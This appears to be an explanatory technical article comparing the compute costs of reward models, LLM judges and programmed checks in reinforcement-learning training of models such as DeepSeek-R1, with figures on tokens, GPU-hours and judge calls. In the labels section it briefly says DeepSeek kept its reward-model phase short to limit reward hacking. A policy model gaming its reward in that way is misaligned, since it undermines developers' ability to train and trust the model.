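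Whether 503,000 tokens is a lot depends on how much the policy writes. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the general examples in the model's fine-tuning data averaged 1,420 tokens, including the reasoning trace. A batch of 512 such outputs contains about 727,000 tokens, so the high-effort judge would write about 70% as much as the policy. The mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens, so for a batch of those the judge would write only 16% as much. A judge may need to reason longer about longer outputs, but it probably still uses less compute relative to the policy when the policy reasons at length.

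Meta's training ran about six times slower on the same hardware when the judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each answer individually. Eight answers per prompt make 28 pairs, so the judge had to give 3.5 times as many verdicts. The length of each comparison probably explains much of the remaining slowdown. *RankBuffer* (2026) reports the judge's total token use, both input and output, in a similar experiment with eight answers per prompt. Comparing all pairs took 3.3 times as many calls as scoring single answers but 7.5 times as many tokens, because the judge had to read two answers in each call.

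### Why a reward model is cheaper to run

A language model normally needs one pass through its network for every token it generates, so a verdict of 982 tokens takes about 982 passes, one after another. A reward model generates no text, so it needs only one pass, which processes the whole prompt and response in parallel. In R1's training, the reference model for the KL penalty already needed a similar pass over every output, so the reward model added more of the same kind of work.

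A judge needs more compute to read longer text. Doubling the length can more than double the compute, because a standard network compares each token with all the earlier ones. R1's safety model read both the trace and the answer, while its helpfulness model skipped the trace. For an output with a 900-token trace and a 300-token answer, the safety model therefore had to read four times as much.

Long records can also exceed the amount of text a judge can process at once. Wan and colleagues found that when judging a computer-use agent's attempt with 52 screenshots, CUAJudge's largest single request was about 80,000 tokens, while SeekJudge's was about 12,000 because it uses a written timeline.

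### Labels, training and retraining

A reward model takes little compute to run partly because much of the work is done beforehand. V3 wrote at least 264,000 evaluations, four per pair, to produce the 66,000 pairs used to train R1's helpfulness model, and more for pairs that DeepSeek discarded. The 400 steps that used reward models produced about 205,000 outputs. V3 could have scored each output directly with fewer evaluations than it wrote for the training pairs, although comparing every pair of outputs for the same prompt would have taken about 1.5 million. A reward model saves more compute the more outputs it scores, but DeepSeek kept this phase short to limit hacking.

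Meta trained its reasoning judges on about 164,000 labels from gpt-oss-120b. If the labels were about as long as the high-effort judges' own verdicts, gpt-oss-120b generated roughly 160 million tokens. Training a judge to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning took two or three passes through the data, at about 80 A100 GPU-hours per pass. The reinforcement learning that followed took another 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours. Together, these two stages took 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, well below the 3,840 used to host the judge for one policy run, and Meta used its judges to train several policies.

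*REAL* (2026) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning took about 100 A100 GPU-hours. Training Prometheus 2, an earlier judge of the same size that learned from examples, took 800.

Developers use this compute again each time they retrain a judge because the policy has moved too far for the old one. If DeepSeek had trained a new judge for every 400 steps of R1-Zero's run, as often as it replaced the reference model, it would have trained 26 judges. At Meta's GPU-hours per judge, they would have taken between 21,000 and 40,000 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's whole run. A reward model as large as R1's would have taken much more compute to train than Meta's small judges, so DeepSeek's complaint is reasonable for a run of that length. Updating an existing judge on recent outputs, as DeepSeek had done for *DeepSeekMath*, should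 take less compute than training a new one, but the new outputs still need labels.

### R1's total cost and the cost of programmed checks

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a total of 147,000 H800 GPU-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $294,000. This excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base and the preliminary experiments on a smaller model. DeepSeek gives no separate figure for the reward models, so we can't tell how much they added or how much DeepSeek saved by using programs instead for most of the training.

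Programmed checks also take time. DeepSeek says that its checks tended to be slow, and that it hid the delay by running them while the GPUs did other work. Large neural networks are harder to overlap with that work because they need the same GPUs. DeepSeek's system moved each model from GPU memory to ordinary memory or disk when its phase of the step ended, to make room for the next model.

Programs also take people's time, which GPU-hours don't measure. Wan and colleagues point out that checking computer-use tasks can require a separate program for each application, which may break when the application changes. A stored answer, such as the name of a company's chief executive, can also go out of date. A judge that reads screenshots avoids some of this maintenance.

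### Cheaper judging

Judges can run in parallel with other work too. Wan and colleagues' judge describes each step of an attempt while the agent is still acting, when the GPUs would otherwise be idle until the computer responds. Only the final verdict has to wait until the end. This cut the overhead, which was mostly time spent waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction, and shortened the whole round by about 17%, from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds.

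For judges that compare answers, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, propose comparing each new answer with a few fixed ones, called anchors, instead of with every other answer in its group. With m answers and n anchors, this takes m × n comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes m(m − 1) ÷ 2. Anchors therefore save work only if

n < (m − 1) ÷ 2

For R1's groups of 16, comparing each answer with eight anchors would take 128 comparisons, slightly more than the 120 needed to compare all pairs. For groups of 64, it would take 512 instead of 2,016. Wang and colleagues found that 8 or 16 anchors were enough for substantial gains, but they tested only groups of 8 and 16 answers, where using that many anchors doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. They also improved results by taking the majority of eight votes on each comparison, which multiplies the compute by eight.

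*RankBuffer* reuses earlier judgments instead. For each question, it stores a few past answers ranked from worst to best. The judge places each new answer in this ranking with a single call, then compares new answers with one another only if they land in the same position. The table shows the judge's work over 200 training steps and the policy's average score on four benchmarks.

| Method | Judge calls | Tokens read and written | Average score |
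|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 31,374 | 25.0 million | 53.1 |
| Compare all pairs | 103,035 | 188.3 million | 56.4 |
| RankBuffer | 36,861 | 88.8 million | 57.3 |

RankBuffer needed less than half as many tokens as comparing all pairs. It still needed 3.6 times as many as scoring single answers, because the judge has to reread the stored answers each time. The benchmark scores are weak evidence of quality, since the same Qwen model judged the answers during training and on the benchmarks.

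The method also works best when questions recur. In this experiment, the policy saw each of 1,000 questions four times. R1's last 400 steps could cover at most 12,800 questions, and its general training data alone contained about 78,000, so few questions would have appeared twice. The stored answers would have had to come from another source, such as the existing dataset of ranked answers that RankBuffer started from.

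A smaller judge saves compute more directly, if the training method can tolerate its errors. Ackermann and colleagues found that a policy trained with their gradient penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge matched one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty. But training took 84 minutes instead of 88, a small saving, because calculating the penalty takes time.

In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta and colleagues saved much more compute by replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with eight classifiers of about 400 million parameters each. Each classifier checks one thing, such as whether the source document contains the answer to a question the policy generated. This cut a training run from 240 to 48 GPU-hours, plus a one-time 24 GPU-hours to train the classifiers. Average accuracy dropped from 86.3% to 85.8% on nine familiar benchmarks, and by 1.5 and 0.6 points on two less familiar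 ones. These benchmarks have known answers, so measuring accuracy didn't require another judge.

The classifiers were trained on verdicts the large judge gave in earlier runs, and the 24 GPU-hours exclude the compute used to produce those verdicts. A developer who has already used a large judge for the same task can reuse its verdicts, but one starting a new task has to spend compute generating them first.
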